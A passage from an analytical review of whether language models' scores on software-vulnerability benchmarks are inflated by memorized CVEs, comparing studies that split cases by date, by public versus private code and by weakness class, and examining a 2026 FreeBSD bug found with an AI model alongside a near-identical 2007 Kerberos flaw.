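F1 also rises with the share of vulnerable cases, as the example of Devign and VentiVul showed. For a model that finds 60% of vulnerable methods and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, F1 rises from 0.44 to 0.50 when that share rises from 15% to 20%. That gain is larger than any in the table, so a slightly higher share of vulnerable cases in the newer group could have produced every gain there.

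The older group is also a poor test of memorization. Because the test set starts in July 2023, GPT-4o's older cases span only about three months before its cutoff, which left people little time to write about these CVEs before the training data ended. Log4Shell, which had been public for almost two years by the cutoff, is too old for this test set. The comparison could therefore come out the same whether or not GPT-4o had memorized the famous Java vulnerabilities.

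The researchers suggest that the older cases may be harder. If so, the comparison can't measure the effect of memory, because the greater difficulty could cancel out any advantage from having seen them in training.

*A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, a 2026 workshop paper by Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, also found that models did better on vulnerabilities disclosed after their training cutoffs, but the task was to help decide which vulnerabilities an organization should fix first. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered four questions about each of 384 CVEs, half from before the cutoffs and half from after: whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much technical damage it could do, and how badly it could harm the organization's mission or people's wellbeing. The prompts supplied descriptions and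 other public records, so the models didn't have to find anything in code.

The 12 ways of prompting brought the total to 144 combinations of model, prompt and question. The average F1 was 0.393 for the older CVEs and 0.437 for the newer ones. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.005 to 0.093 (p = 0.075), so the gain could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the 144 combinations as independent although they all use the same CVEs. If the newer half included some easy cases, many combinations would improve together.

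Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that what models had learned about older CVEs hurt their performance. Information about a vulnerability in databases and advisories changes over time, so a model may have learned several conflicting versions. For a new CVE, it has only the records in the prompt. This explanation is reasonable, but the study didn't test it, and two details point to other causes.

Gaps in the answer key might distort the comparison between older and newer CVEs. For CVE-2019-2861, the key lists no known exploitation, although a public archive of attack code has an entry for it. A model that remembered the attack code could answer correctly and be marked wrong. Older CVEs have had more time to accumulate information that the key lacks, so memory might lower a model's measured score on them without making the model any worse.

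The other is the question about mission and wellbeing. The researchers set the correct answer themselves by describing the organization as high, medium or low risk, so no model could have memorized it from a CVE's history. Even so, Gemini did worse on the newer CVEs with all 12 prompts. This result must be due to chance or to some difference between the two groups other than memorized answers. Either could also have affected the other three questions.

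### Opposite results within one benchmark

In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on the stages of a penetration test, an authorized attack on a system to find its weaknesses. They built 12 vulnerable web environments, and experts wrote the reference answers. In the first stage they tested, the model plans web searches to find weaknesses that might affect the target. In the later stages, it filters out those that don't apply, decides which to attack next, writes an exploit (code or a command that carries out the attack), and repairs exploits that fail to run.

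For their contamination check, the researchers divided the tasks by whether the vulnerability involved was public before each model's cutoff. Averaged over the nine models, the scores were:

| Stage | Before cutoff | All others | Models with a higher score before cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering weaknesses | 0.37 | 0.17 | 9 of 9 |
| Filtering | 0.58 | 0.49 | 7 of 9 |
| Choosing the next attack | 0.45 | 0.31 | 7 of 9 |
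| Exploit runs without syntax errors | 0.56 | 0.74 | 2 of 9 |
| Exploit achieves its effect | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0 of 9 |
| Repairing a failed exploit | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1 of 9, with 1 tie |

Yang and colleagues correctly conclude that models had no consistent advantage on older vulnerabilities across the stages, but this is only because the stages had large differences in opposite directions. Every model did better on older vulnerabilities when gathering weaknesses, with an average score more than twice as high, but did better on newer ones when writing working exploits, with an average score more than ten times as high.

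The benchmark contains 208 public CVEs and 83 weaknesses that have no CVE or that nobody had disclosed. The "others" are those 83, whatever the model's cutoff, plus the CVEs from after the cutoff. There are only 53 such CVEs for GPT-4o and 13 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison is therefore mostly between weaknesses with and without a CVE, which differ in many ways besides exposure.

Ease of search can explain much of the pattern. A web search easily finds a CVE's standard entry in a public database, but descriptions of other weaknesses are scattered across blogs and forums, and the models found only 17% of them. The models could therefore do better at gathering CVEs without having memorized any.

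For exploits, the advantage may reverse because weaknesses without a CVE include problems such as weak passwords and wrong settings, which are often simple to exploit. CVEs can require long and exact inputs. For example, an exploit for CVE-2023-25826 needs twelve parameters, and GPT-4o supplied four. The second group may also have been very small in this stage. For five of the models, its success rate matched 3/7, 4/7 or 5/7 to two decimals, which suggests perhaps seven or fourteen tasks.

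The design limits how much memory could help in the later stages, because each model received the relevant details of the vulnerability as part of the task, and the researchers had not published the tasks or answers before the test. Knowing about a CVE in advance could help most in the gathering stage, for instance by suggesting what to search for. The models' advantage on older vulnerabilities was also most consistent in that stage. A comparison restricted to CVEs could show whether any of that advantage is due to memory.

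### Errors in the reasoning

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) examines models' explanations, whereas the studies above measure whether the answers were right. The paper's tool, VERA, makes a model record its analysis in fixed fields, such as which memory the code allocates and where the code frees it. VERA then checks the record against the code, mostly with ordinary programs and sometimes with a language model.

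The researchers tested VERA on 851 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions, 269 of which they collected themselves. To address contamination, they included CVEs from after the models' training and found no significant difference in the rate of reasoning errors. They concluded that contamination alone does not explain the errors. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so readers cannot tell how small a difference it could have detected.

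Even a precise result of this kind would reveal little about whether scores are inflated. Hu and colleagues found almost the same error rates in explanations of correct and incorrect verdicts, with a difference of at most 5 percentage points in each check they compared. So memory might have turned many wrong verdicts into right ones without changing the rate of reasoning errors, because a model that remembers the verdict but invents a reason still makes a reasoning error.

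In a separate check in the same paper, two security experts read models' free-form explanations for 64 pairs from SVEN, an older public collection. Claude Sonnet 5 referred to known CVEs, fixes or similar outside knowledge in 44% of its answers, and 61% of these claims were wrong. The two GPT models and the Gemma model in the check almost never referred to such knowledge.

In one case, Sonnet 5 was shown the vulnerable and repaired versions of `kvm_ioctl_create_device`, a Linux kernel function, and called both vulnerable, citing CVE-2019-6974. The researchers count the citation as an error because that CVE concerns reference counting and the expected answer was use-after-free, the use of memory that the program has already released. But a reference-counting mistake can cause a use-after-free, so the model may have recognized the function correctly and overlooked the repair. If so, recalling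 the CVE helped it with the vulnerable version and hurt it with the repaired one. On patched pairs, these effects can cancel out, so the model may score the same on old and new cases even though it relied on recall for the old ones.

### What else differs between old and new cases

Vulnerable code is often much older than its CVE, as with Heartbleed. While testing agents on CyberGym, Wang and colleagues found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities that had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. If they received CVEs now, they would count as new in a test, even though models could have trained on the code years earlier.

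A date comparison can therefore show the effect of memorized advisories, fixes and labels, but not the effect of familiar code. If knowing a project's code helps a model analyze it, scores rise for vulnerabilities disclosed both before and after the cutoff, so the difference between them doesn't show the benefit. A company scanning a popular open-source project will get the same benefit from familiarity, but one scanning private code won't, even if the model did equally well before and after its cutoff.

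Projects sometimes publish a fix before the CVE, so the fix may be in a model's training data even if the CVE was published after the training cutoff. *JavaVulBench* sorts cases by the CVE's publication date, so it would count such a vulnerability as new to the model. Sorting by the date of the first public fix would avoid this problem but leave fewer cases in the newer group.

Training cutoffs are imprecise. *JavaVulBench*, for example, lists July 2023 for CodeLlama, although that model's training data ends around September 2022. Training data also usually underrepresents the last months before a cutoff, because people keep writing about events long after they happen. A vulnerability disclosed a month before the cutoff may therefore be almost as new to the model as one disclosed a month after. Both problems make the model's exposure to vulnerabilities from before and after the cutoff more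 similar, which shrinks the measured difference. Al Haddad and colleagues reduced them by leaving out CVEs from the three months between their models' earliest and latest cutoffs.

A developer may state the cutoff for pre-training and then fine-tune the model on more recent code or security data. Developers also update models without changing the name customers use to call them. Yang and colleagues therefore list the dated version of each model along with its name, but an outsider can't learn from a version date what the last rounds of training contained. Web access causes a similar problem during the test, because an agent can read an advisory it was never trained on. It therefore matters that Ding and Wu switched web search off.

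Changes in difficulty are probably the largest problem, since they can push the result either way. GLM-5.3 did better on CyberGym's recent tasks, although newer vulnerabilities might be harder because years of automated testing have already found the easy ones. Success in CyberGym also depends heavily on the length of the input that triggers the crash. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best when the known crashing input was shorter than 10 bytes, and succeeded only about 10% of the time when it was longer than 100 bytes. If long inputs were more common among the newer tasks, scores would fall after the cutoff even if memorization had no effect.

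The mix of weaknesses can change too. Among the pairs that Hu and colleagues took from existing collections, 28% were use-after-free flaws and 13% were failures to release a resource. Among the pairs they collected themselves, the shares were 7% and 1%. The newer CVEs in CWE-Trace cover far fewer weakness classes than its older ones.

New projects can matter as much as new dates. *JavaVulBench* also trained small detectors and tested them on different divisions of its data. In the date-based division, they trained on CVEs from before 2023 and faced CVEs from July 2023 on. In the project-based one, no project appeared in both the training and the test data. The F1 scores of two detectors show how differently the divisions can work:

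| Detector | Random division | By project | By date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 |

UniXcoder's score fell most on later CVEs. DeepSeek-Coder's score barely fell on them, but it did very badly on unfamiliar projects. These detectors learned from labeled examples, so their scores don't measure what a commercial model memorized in pre-training. But the results show that a drop in score after a certain date can come partly from new projects, and that a stable score over time doesn't mean a model can handle code from projects it hasn't seen.

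A second model with a later cutoff can help separate difficulty from exposure. In CyberGym, 142 tasks are newer than GPT-4.1's cutoff and 88 are newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so 54 tasks are new to the first model but not to the second. If memory matters, GPT-4.1 should trail Claude 3.7 Sonnet by more on those 54 than on tasks older than both cutoffs. Both models attempt the same tasks, so changes in difficulty largely cancel out. But at success rates around 10%, each model would solve only about five of the 54, far too few to show whether memory matters. Reliably detecting a drop from 10% to 5% takes about 430 cases in each group, and a drop from 10% to 7.5% takes about 2,000.

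## Are the best-documented weakness classes inflated the most?

Nobody has measured this well. Only one study seems to have compared detection on public and private code by weakness class. Its scores dropped less from public to private code for injection flaws than for access-control flaws, though one would expect memorization to help most with injection. But the study had only ten private injection cases, and its public and private access-control cases may not be the same kind of flaw.

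The hypothesis is that models have memorized more about weakness classes with many public examples and write-ups. Textbooks, advisories and exercises cover injection flaws, cross-site scripting (XSS) and buffer overflows at length, so if the hypothesis is right, scores on these classes should be inflated more than scores on obscure ones. In an injection flaw, an attacker's input becomes part of a command, such as a database query. XSS is a variant in which the input becomes part of a web page and runs in other users' browsers. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of a block of memory.

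*LLM-CSEC*, a 2025 study of AI-generated C and C++ code, counts 11,480 CVEs for CWE-119, the general class of memory-buffer errors, and 10,462 for CWE-787, out-of-bounds writes, but only 483 for CWE-415, in which a program releases the same memory twice. The counts are incomplete. They include no CVEs for CWE-22, path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file name such as `../../secret` to reach files outside the permitted directory, although that class has many.

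### Documentation of a class and of a case

A class can have thousands of CVEs without any one of them being well known. Inflation depends on whether the model has seen the particular test case and how much that helps. For a weakness class c, the earlier formula becomes

inflation_c = p_c × (s1_c − s0_c)

where p_c is the share of the class's test cases that the model has seen, and s1_c and s0_c are its success rates with and without exposure. Many public examples of a class may raise p_c. They also teach the general pattern, which raises s0_c and leaves less for memory to add. The following numbers are invented:

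| Invented example | Cases seen | Success if seen | Success if unseen | Score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented class | 80% | 75% | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| Obscure class | 40% | 50% | 20% | 32% | 12 points |

Here the well-documented class has by far the higher score but the smaller inflation. The hypothesis could still be true, but a high score on injection flaws is not evidence for it.

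### High scores without memorized cases

Some flaws are simply easier to see. These two invented lines of Java show the difference:

```java
// Injection: the user's text becomes part of the query
db.query("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'");

// Access control: may this user see this invoice?
return invoices.find(request.get("id"));
```

The first line is suspicious in almost any program. The second is a flaw only if the application should have checked the user's rights and didn't do so elsewhere. *Routing Ceilings Are Domain-Independent* (2026) similarly distinguishes hard-coded passwords, which a model can detect from a few neighboring tokens, from access control, which requires it to relate a resource to the check that protects it. As expected, GPT-OSS-120B scored lower on access control, but Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on both classes.

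*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested 13 models on ten broad groups of weaknesses and compared the best F1 in each group with the group's share of three public collections:

| Group | Share of public collections | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect calculation | 5.8% | 0.713 |
| Resource control, including out-of-bounds reads | 56.2% | 0.700 |
| Improper neutralization, including injection and XSS | 7.3% | 0.605 |
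| Access control | 6.8% | 0.605 |
| Handling of exceptional conditions | 7.0% | 0.479 |
| Incorrect comparison | 0.5% | 0.400 |

The paper concludes that models do best on common vulnerabilities with simple, fixed patterns. However, it calls exceptional conditions "rare" because of the kind of situation involved, even though they make up a larger share of the collections than incorrect calculation. Across all ten groups, the rank correlation between share and best F1 is about 0.5, which could be due to chance with so few groups. Models did no better on injection than on access control.

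Repair results don't follow the amount of documentation either. In *CVE-Factory* (2026), ten models tried to repair 190 CVEs. XSS was the most frequent class, but the models repaired only 25.1% of those cases. They repaired 46.6% of operating-system command injection cases and 10.8% of code injection cases, though both kinds of injection are well known.

A perfect score on a class may also be based on very few cases. *MultiVer* (2026), a detector made up of several AI agents, found all eight injection cases and all four XSS cases in the SecurityEval test. For four out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate starts at about 40%. MultiVer also found all five cases of open redirect, a less famous flaw in which a website forwards users to an address an attacker chose.

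Success rates can differ by about 20 percentage points between weakness classes even when the models can't have memorized the flaws. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) inserted new vulnerabilities into real open-source projects and asked AI agents to find and repair them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 79.5% of attempts on cryptography and secrets, but no agent exceeded 58.3% on trust boundaries and request handling.

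The tool around a model can also affect its score on a weakness class. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, compared AI reviewers with the conventional scanner sold by their employer, Snyk. The security-review command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, excludes or restricts reports about three classes, among them open redirect. Claude Opus 5 found 9 of 20 vulnerabilities in these classes with that command and 16 with a general audit prompt. Someone who compared only the class scores might have attributed to the model's training a difference that came from its instructions.

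### Five models on public and private Java code

To measure the effect of exposure, researchers need scores for the same weakness class on code the model has seen and code it hasn't. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues (2025), from the Technical University of Munich and the software company CQSE, came closest to this in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, which they presented at the software engineering conference ASE.

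Their public cases came from CWE-Bench-Java, a collection of 120 open-source Java projects, each with one known CVE. They left out 20 projects for technical reasons, such as a file being too long for a model to read. The 35 private cases came from Teamscale, CQSE's commercial tool for monitoring code quality. Teamscale has more than 1.7 million lines of Java and TypeScript, and CQSE records its security bugs in an internal tracker without CVE numbers. Security experts had confirmed all 35 vulnerabilities.

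For each case, the researchers gave the model the vulnerable version of every source file that the fix later changed, and asked which methods were part of a vulnerability. One public case is CVE-2018-1002201, a "Zip Slip" flaw in a Java library for ZIP archives. The method `process` builds an output path from a name stored in the archive, so a name containing `..` can place a file outside the intended directory. The fix adds a check to `process`, and a model counts as finding the flaw if it names that method.

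A case counted as found if at least one reported vulnerability included at least one method that the fix had changed. Every reported vulnerability without such a method was a false alarm. The results were:

| Model | Precision, public | Precision, private | F1, public | F1, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
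| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| o3-mini | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Mean precision fell from 56% to 34%, recall fell from 67% to 45%, and F1 fell by about 20 percentage points. The drop in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. The printed figures imply that false alarms rose from about 0.6 per public case to about 1.0 per private case, though some of these could be real flaws that nobody had recorded.

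### Results by class

The researchers sorted the cases into two broad classes, because the private vulnerabilities had no CWE labels and were too few for a finer division. The public set had 46 access-control and 54 injection cases, and the private set had 25 and 10. The injection cases in the public set were command injection, code injection and XSS. It had no SQL injection, probably the best-documented kind of all. The F1 scores were:

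| Model | Access control, public | Access control, private | Injection, public | Injection, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| o3-mini | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

On average, F1 fell by 27 points for access control and 16 for injection, though GPT-4o did slightly better on the private injection flaws. If exposure caused the whole drop, access control scores would be inflated more than injection scores, contrary to the hypothesis.

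The results varied by model, however. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost more on injection (30 points) than on access control (19), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly the same amount on both. The smaller average loss on injection comes mainly from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which each found 7 of the 10 private injection cases, compared with one for Gemini.

With ten cases, one more detection changes recall by 10 points. GPT-4o had the largest difference between the classes in how much recall changed. Its recall fell from 85% to 52% on access control and rose from 69% to 70% on injection, a difference of about 34 points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 72 points. Averaging over the five models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they were all tested on the same ten cases.

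The mix of classes doesn't explain the overall drop. Access control made up 71% of the private cases and 46% of the public ones, but on the public cases the models found access-control flaws more often than injection flaws (72% compared with 63%). With the private set's mix, mean recall on the public set would have been about 70% instead of 67%, and the drop would have been slightly larger.

### Different flaws under the same label

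All 46 public access-control cases were path traversal. Dozono and colleagues put path traversal in this class because it gives an attacker access to files outside a restricted directory. The private class was broader by design and could include, for example, a failure to check whether a user may open a certain project.

Finding path traversal and finding a missing permission check are quite different tasks. Path traversal often has a visible pattern, in which a program takes a name from outside, joins it to a directory and opens the result without checking where it leads. Finding a missing permission check requires knowledge of who should be allowed to do what in the product. *CVE-Factory* counts access control and path traversal as separate categories and found repair rates of 27.1% for access control and 17.9% for path traversal. Path traversal was harder there, so we can't assume that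 the mismatch made the private cases harder. But the mismatch can easily produce a difference between public and private scores that has nothing to do with memory.

The comparison also may not be between a well-documented class and an obscure one. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* gives path traversal as an example of a less common class and XSS as one of the most common. But path traversal supplied nearly half of the public cases here, and one form of it, Zip Slip, is famous. A larger loss on path traversal would therefore be weak evidence about how inflation varies with documentation, even if memorization explained the entire loss.

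### What else separates public from private code

The public cases come from 100 projects, but all 35 private cases come from one product, Teamscale. If Teamscale's design is hard for models to follow, that would affect every private case. The significance tests treat the cases as independent, so they can show that the models did worse on these vulnerabilities, but not that they do worse on private code in general. Dozono and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their work a case study.

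Private code can also differ from public code in style, size and purpose. Publicly reported vulnerabilities may be easier to recognize than those a company finds and fixes internally. Leaving out public projects with extremely long files may have made the public set easier too.

The scoring could add to the gap. Suppose the files shown to a model contain 20 methods and the model names three at random, all as part of one vulnerability. It has a 15% chance of success if the fix changed one method and a 60% chance if the fix changed five. If the public fixes changed more methods than those in the other set, or their files contained fewer methods, models would score higher on the public set without any memory or analysis. The paper doesn't compare the two sets on either measure.

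*CWE-bench* shows roughly how much results on two sets can differ without exposure. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of their tasks and kept 150 private, but the vulnerabilities in both sets were new when they tested the models. Success rates on the two sets still differed by an average of 2.7 points, regardless of direction. The largest differences were 7.8 points in favor of the public set, for Hy4 Preview, and 6.3 points in favor of the private set, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. When differences in opposite directions are allowed to cancel, the average is only 0.7 points. Dozono's drop is much larger than any of these differences, so it is unlikely to be just noise. But the two Java sets have little in common besides the language, whereas both parts of *CWE-bench* came from the same process.

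Even if the public and private sets were equally difficult, the drop between them would combine the effect of memorized advisories and fixes with the effect of familiar code. A date comparison mostly leaves out the second effect. The public-private gap is therefore the better guide for a company that wants to scan its own code, but it overstates how much the models have memorized about particular CVEs.

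Results from other tasks suggest that the gap varies by language. Dozono and colleagues cite earlier work by Ahmed, Bird and colleagues on completing and summarizing code, which found that performance dropped significantly on private code in C++ but did not differ significantly between open-source and private code in C#. The effect for Java vulnerabilities may therefore not carry over to other languages.

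### The same study's date comparison

Dozono and colleagues also divided the public cases by the year of the CVE. All five models did worse on the newer group:

| Model | Training cutoff | F1, before 2023 (81 cases) | F1, from 2023 on (19 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
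| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

The drop was largest for o3-mini, from 0.70 to 0.44. It was statistically significant, as were the drops in recall for o3-mini and GPT-4o. These three results come from 15 tests with no correction for multiple testing, and the researchers call the comparison inconclusive.

The 19 newer CVEs don't really provide a post-cutoff test, because only one dates from 2024 and at least 18 were public before the cutoffs of both Claude models. For the other three models, CVEs from most of 2023 also came before the cutoff. The Claude results therefore provide almost no evidence about vulnerabilities the models could not have seen. Their scores may have dropped because the newer cases were harder or because less had been written about them.

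The later cutoffs of the Claude models make them a useful control. GPT-4o found 65 of the 81 older cases and 11 of the 19 newer ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 61 and 13. This is what one would expect if GPT-4o lacked information about some of the newer CVEs. But the difference depends on a handful of cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also has a 2023 cutoff, found the same share of each group, 42%.

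The newer group had 9 access-control and 10 injection cases. The paper doesn't report separate scores for them, though with so few cases such scores would hardly have settled the question. In *JavaVulBench*, which also covers Java, most models scored slightly higher after the cutoff, so the drop here is not a general pattern even within Java.

### Training on a class is not memorizing its cases

Some studies have measured how much exposure to a weakness class helps, rather than exposure to particular cases. *JavaVulBench* withheld entire families of weaknesses, such as all XSS cases, when training small detectors, then tested the detectors on those families. GraphCodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.343 on a random split to 0.159. UniXcoder's fell from 0.446 to 0.345, a smaller drop than when the researchers withheld whole projects. The withheld families may also have been harder than average, but detectors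 evidently benefit from having seen other examples of a class. That benefit would also apply to new code, so it doesn't inflate the scores.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Multi-Language Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports a similar result for JavaScript. After additional training, the model CodeQwen1.5 identified more than 60% of the vulnerable functions in seven weakness classes, six of which were among the 20 most common in the training data. It found none in 30 other classes, most of which were very rare in that data. Rare classes probably also had few test functions, so a score of zero was more likely to occur by chance.

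In CWE-Trace, additional training didn't improve detection more on the classes covered by the training labels than on other classes. But training on a collection with five labeled classes increased how often models named those classes exactly, by up to 33 percentage points, or five of 15 samples. Zibaeirad and Vieira call this brittle specialization because the models didn't get better at naming other classes. A model can learn to give a familiar label more often without getting better at finding the flaw.

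### Renaming results by class

Renaming would be an easier way to compare classes, because each case serves as its own control. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) renamed variables, methods and classes in the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of small Java test programs, and found that most models did worse. Korda and Evron think this benchmark is probably in the training data of modern code models. But the published comparison combines all weakness classes, and part of the drop may come from removing names that helped the models understand the code.

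*CheckerBench*, in which agents write checkers, measures recognition more directly. Replacing the names in 100 tasks reduced exact CVE recall from 10% to 1% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 8% to 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their success rates fell by only 3 and 2 percentage points, respectively. *CheckerBench* concludes that recognizing a vulnerability adds little in this task. But the agents are given the fix, so recognition may matter more when they have to find the flaw themselves. The results also aren't broken down by weakness class, and each model recalled the CVE in at most ten tasks, too few to compare classes.

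In Li and colleagues' obfuscation study, memory errors and access control ranked high both among the vulnerabilities that models stopped finding after obfuscation and among those they found only afterwards. These rankings use counts of changes rather than rates, so a class with more test files will tend to rank high on both lists. They therefore don't show which class depended most on familiar code.

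### The comparisons that would answer the question

A proper test would cross weakness class with exposure. For two classes A and B, the quantity of interest is the difference between their losses:

D = (A seen − A unseen) − (B seen − B unseen)

If A is the better-documented class, the hypothesis predicts a positive D. "Seen" and "unseen" could mean before and after the cutoff, or public and private. Original and renamed code would be a weaker substitute, because renaming doesn't remove exposure. This is what the studies above provide:

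| Weakness class | Before and after cutoff | Public and private | Original and renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | No data | No data | No separate scores |
| XSS, command and code injection | Case counts only (Dozono) | Scores, but 10 private cases (Dozono) | No separate scores |
| Path traversal | Case counts only (Dozono) | Public scores only (Dozono) | No separate scores |
| Other access control | No data | Private scores, possibly mixed with path traversal (Dozono) | Counts of changes, no rates (Li) |
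| Memory errors | Reasoning errors only, five classes combined (Hu) | No data | Counts of changes, no rates (Li) |
| Obscure classes | No data | No data | No data |

Only the cell with ten private cases has scores on both sides. The memory-error entry comes from Hu and colleagues, whose date comparison did not cover detection scores.

To detect an 11-point difference between the losses of two classes, as in Dozono's averages, a study would need about 600 cases in each of the table's four groups. For a 20-point difference, it would need about 180 per group. Both estimates assume success rates around 60% and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Few companies have that many confirmed vulnerabilities of one class in their own code, so the private cases would have to come from several companies.

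*CWE-bench* could supply part of the comparison once models have trained on its published tasks but not its private ones. But each of its ten classes has only 17 to 40 tasks in total, so it could reveal only very large differences between classes.

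## When a model finds a new bug that resembles an old one, is it remembering?

The model may be remembering, and in the best-known case the public evidence isn't enough to tell. Finding a vulnerability that nobody knew about is better evidence of analysis than most benchmark scores, because the model can't have memorized an advisory, fix or label for it. But the model may have memorized the fix for an almost identical flaw in related code, which can reveal much of the answer.

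### The argument from unknown bugs

A zero-day here means a vulnerability that nobody has discovered before. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rely on zero-days to avoid contamination. They tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that their employer, Anthropic, announced in April 2026. Most of Anthropic's older tests had become too easy for it, and on known bugs the researchers couldn't always tell new ability from memory. When they asked it to write exploits for known flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs, including for CVE-2024-1086. A zero-day can't have been in the training data, they argue, so "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine".

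The argument rules out the most direct kinds of contamination. It is also stronger than a post-cutoff test in one respect, because an undiscovered bug has no fix that could have entered the training data before the CVE was published.

A model that finds a previously unknown bug, or zero-day, has not necessarily worked it out from the code, because it may have seen related material in training. The faulty code has often been public for years, as it had for the nine unknown flaws that Wang and colleagues found while testing agents on CyberGym. The model may also have seen the fix for a near-copy of that code. For example, if a model trained on the commit that fixed Heartbleed found the same missing check in a forgotten copy of OpenSSL, the discovery would be new, but the model could have made it mostly from memory.

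Carlini and colleagues attribute the models' success partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" and point out that most human experts also reuse known kinds of vulnerability.

### Two functions with a common ancestor

CVE-2026-4747 is a buffer overflow in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system used mainly on servers. It is in the code for RPCSEC_GSS, a protocol that computers use to authenticate each other's requests, for example when they share files over a network. According to FreeBSD's advisory (2026), the routine that verifies each incoming packet's signature copies part of the packet into a buffer without checking that it fits. An attacker could use this to run code in the kernel. The flaw affected all supported versions, and the advisory credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic".

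MIT Kerberos, a widely used system for logging in over a network, had almost the same flaw in 2007. The advisory on CVE-2007-3999 from MIT (2007) and the disclosure page for the newer bug, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, allow a direct comparison:

| | MIT Kerberos, 2007 | FreeBSD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | `svcauth_gss_validate` | `svc_rpc_gss_validate` |
| Size of the buffer | 128 bytes | 128 bytes |
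| Header written to it first | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Limit on the data copied after that | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
| Attacker must log in first | No | No |

Both functions have 96 bytes left after the header and may copy up to 400 bytes into that space. Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (2007) quotes the faulty line from MIT's code, which is identical to the line marked in Anthropic's report.

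The resemblance comes from shared ancestry. FreeBSD's *svc_rpcsec_gss.c*, the kernel file with the flaw, carries copyright notices from 2000 for the University of Michigan and the programmer Dug Song. MIT's file has the same notices. A 2008 entry in the change history of FreeBSD describes its first version as "based on an old implementation from the University of Michigan", with many changes. FreeBSD thus seems to have taken the code from the older Michigan version, which lacked MIT's repair. The main dates are:

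| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20, 2007 | MIT receives a report of the Kerberos flaw |
| September 4, 2007 | MIT publishes its advisory and a first patch |
| September 5, 2007 | MIT corrects the patch |
| August 6, 2008 | FreeBSD adds a version of the code for ordinary programs |
| November 3, 2008 | FreeBSD adds the kernel version |
| March 19, 2026 | Carlini reports the flaw to FreeBSD |
| March 26, 2026 | FreeBSD publishes its advisory and patches |

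When Rabson (2008), in *svn commit*, added the kernel version, MIT's fix had been public for 14 months.

The repairs are alike too. MIT added a check that the header and the data together fit into the buffer. Its first patch still allowed an overflow of 32 bytes, the size of the header. markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, also repaired FreeBSD's function with a length check before the copy. Carlini had instead suggested a buffer large enough for the longest permitted data. Carlini's different suggestion is only weak evidence that the 2007 patch played no part in the discovery, because Carlini wrote the report personally and may have chosen the repair.

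The report doesn't mention the Kerberos flaw. Carlini expressed some unease because such a simple and old overflow "feels like something that would have been caught". It had been caught in a different copy of the code, which Carlini apparently didn't know, but we can't infer from that what the model had retained.

### The case for retrieval

The blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (flyingpenguin, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that the training data contained the 2007 fix and that the discovery was "actually just retrieval".

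The training data can't have contained anything about CVE-2026-4747 itself. According to the same post, Anthropic had been using the model internally since February 24, 2026, and MITRE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026) shows that the CVE number was reserved a month later. For the 2007 bug, MIT's advisory includes the whole patch, the Zero Day Initiative's advisory quotes the faulty line, and MITRE's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) names the function and the file. All of this was public long before Anthropic trained the model, so it was probably in the training data. That is an inference, though, and the only evidence for it in the blog post is the age of the fix.

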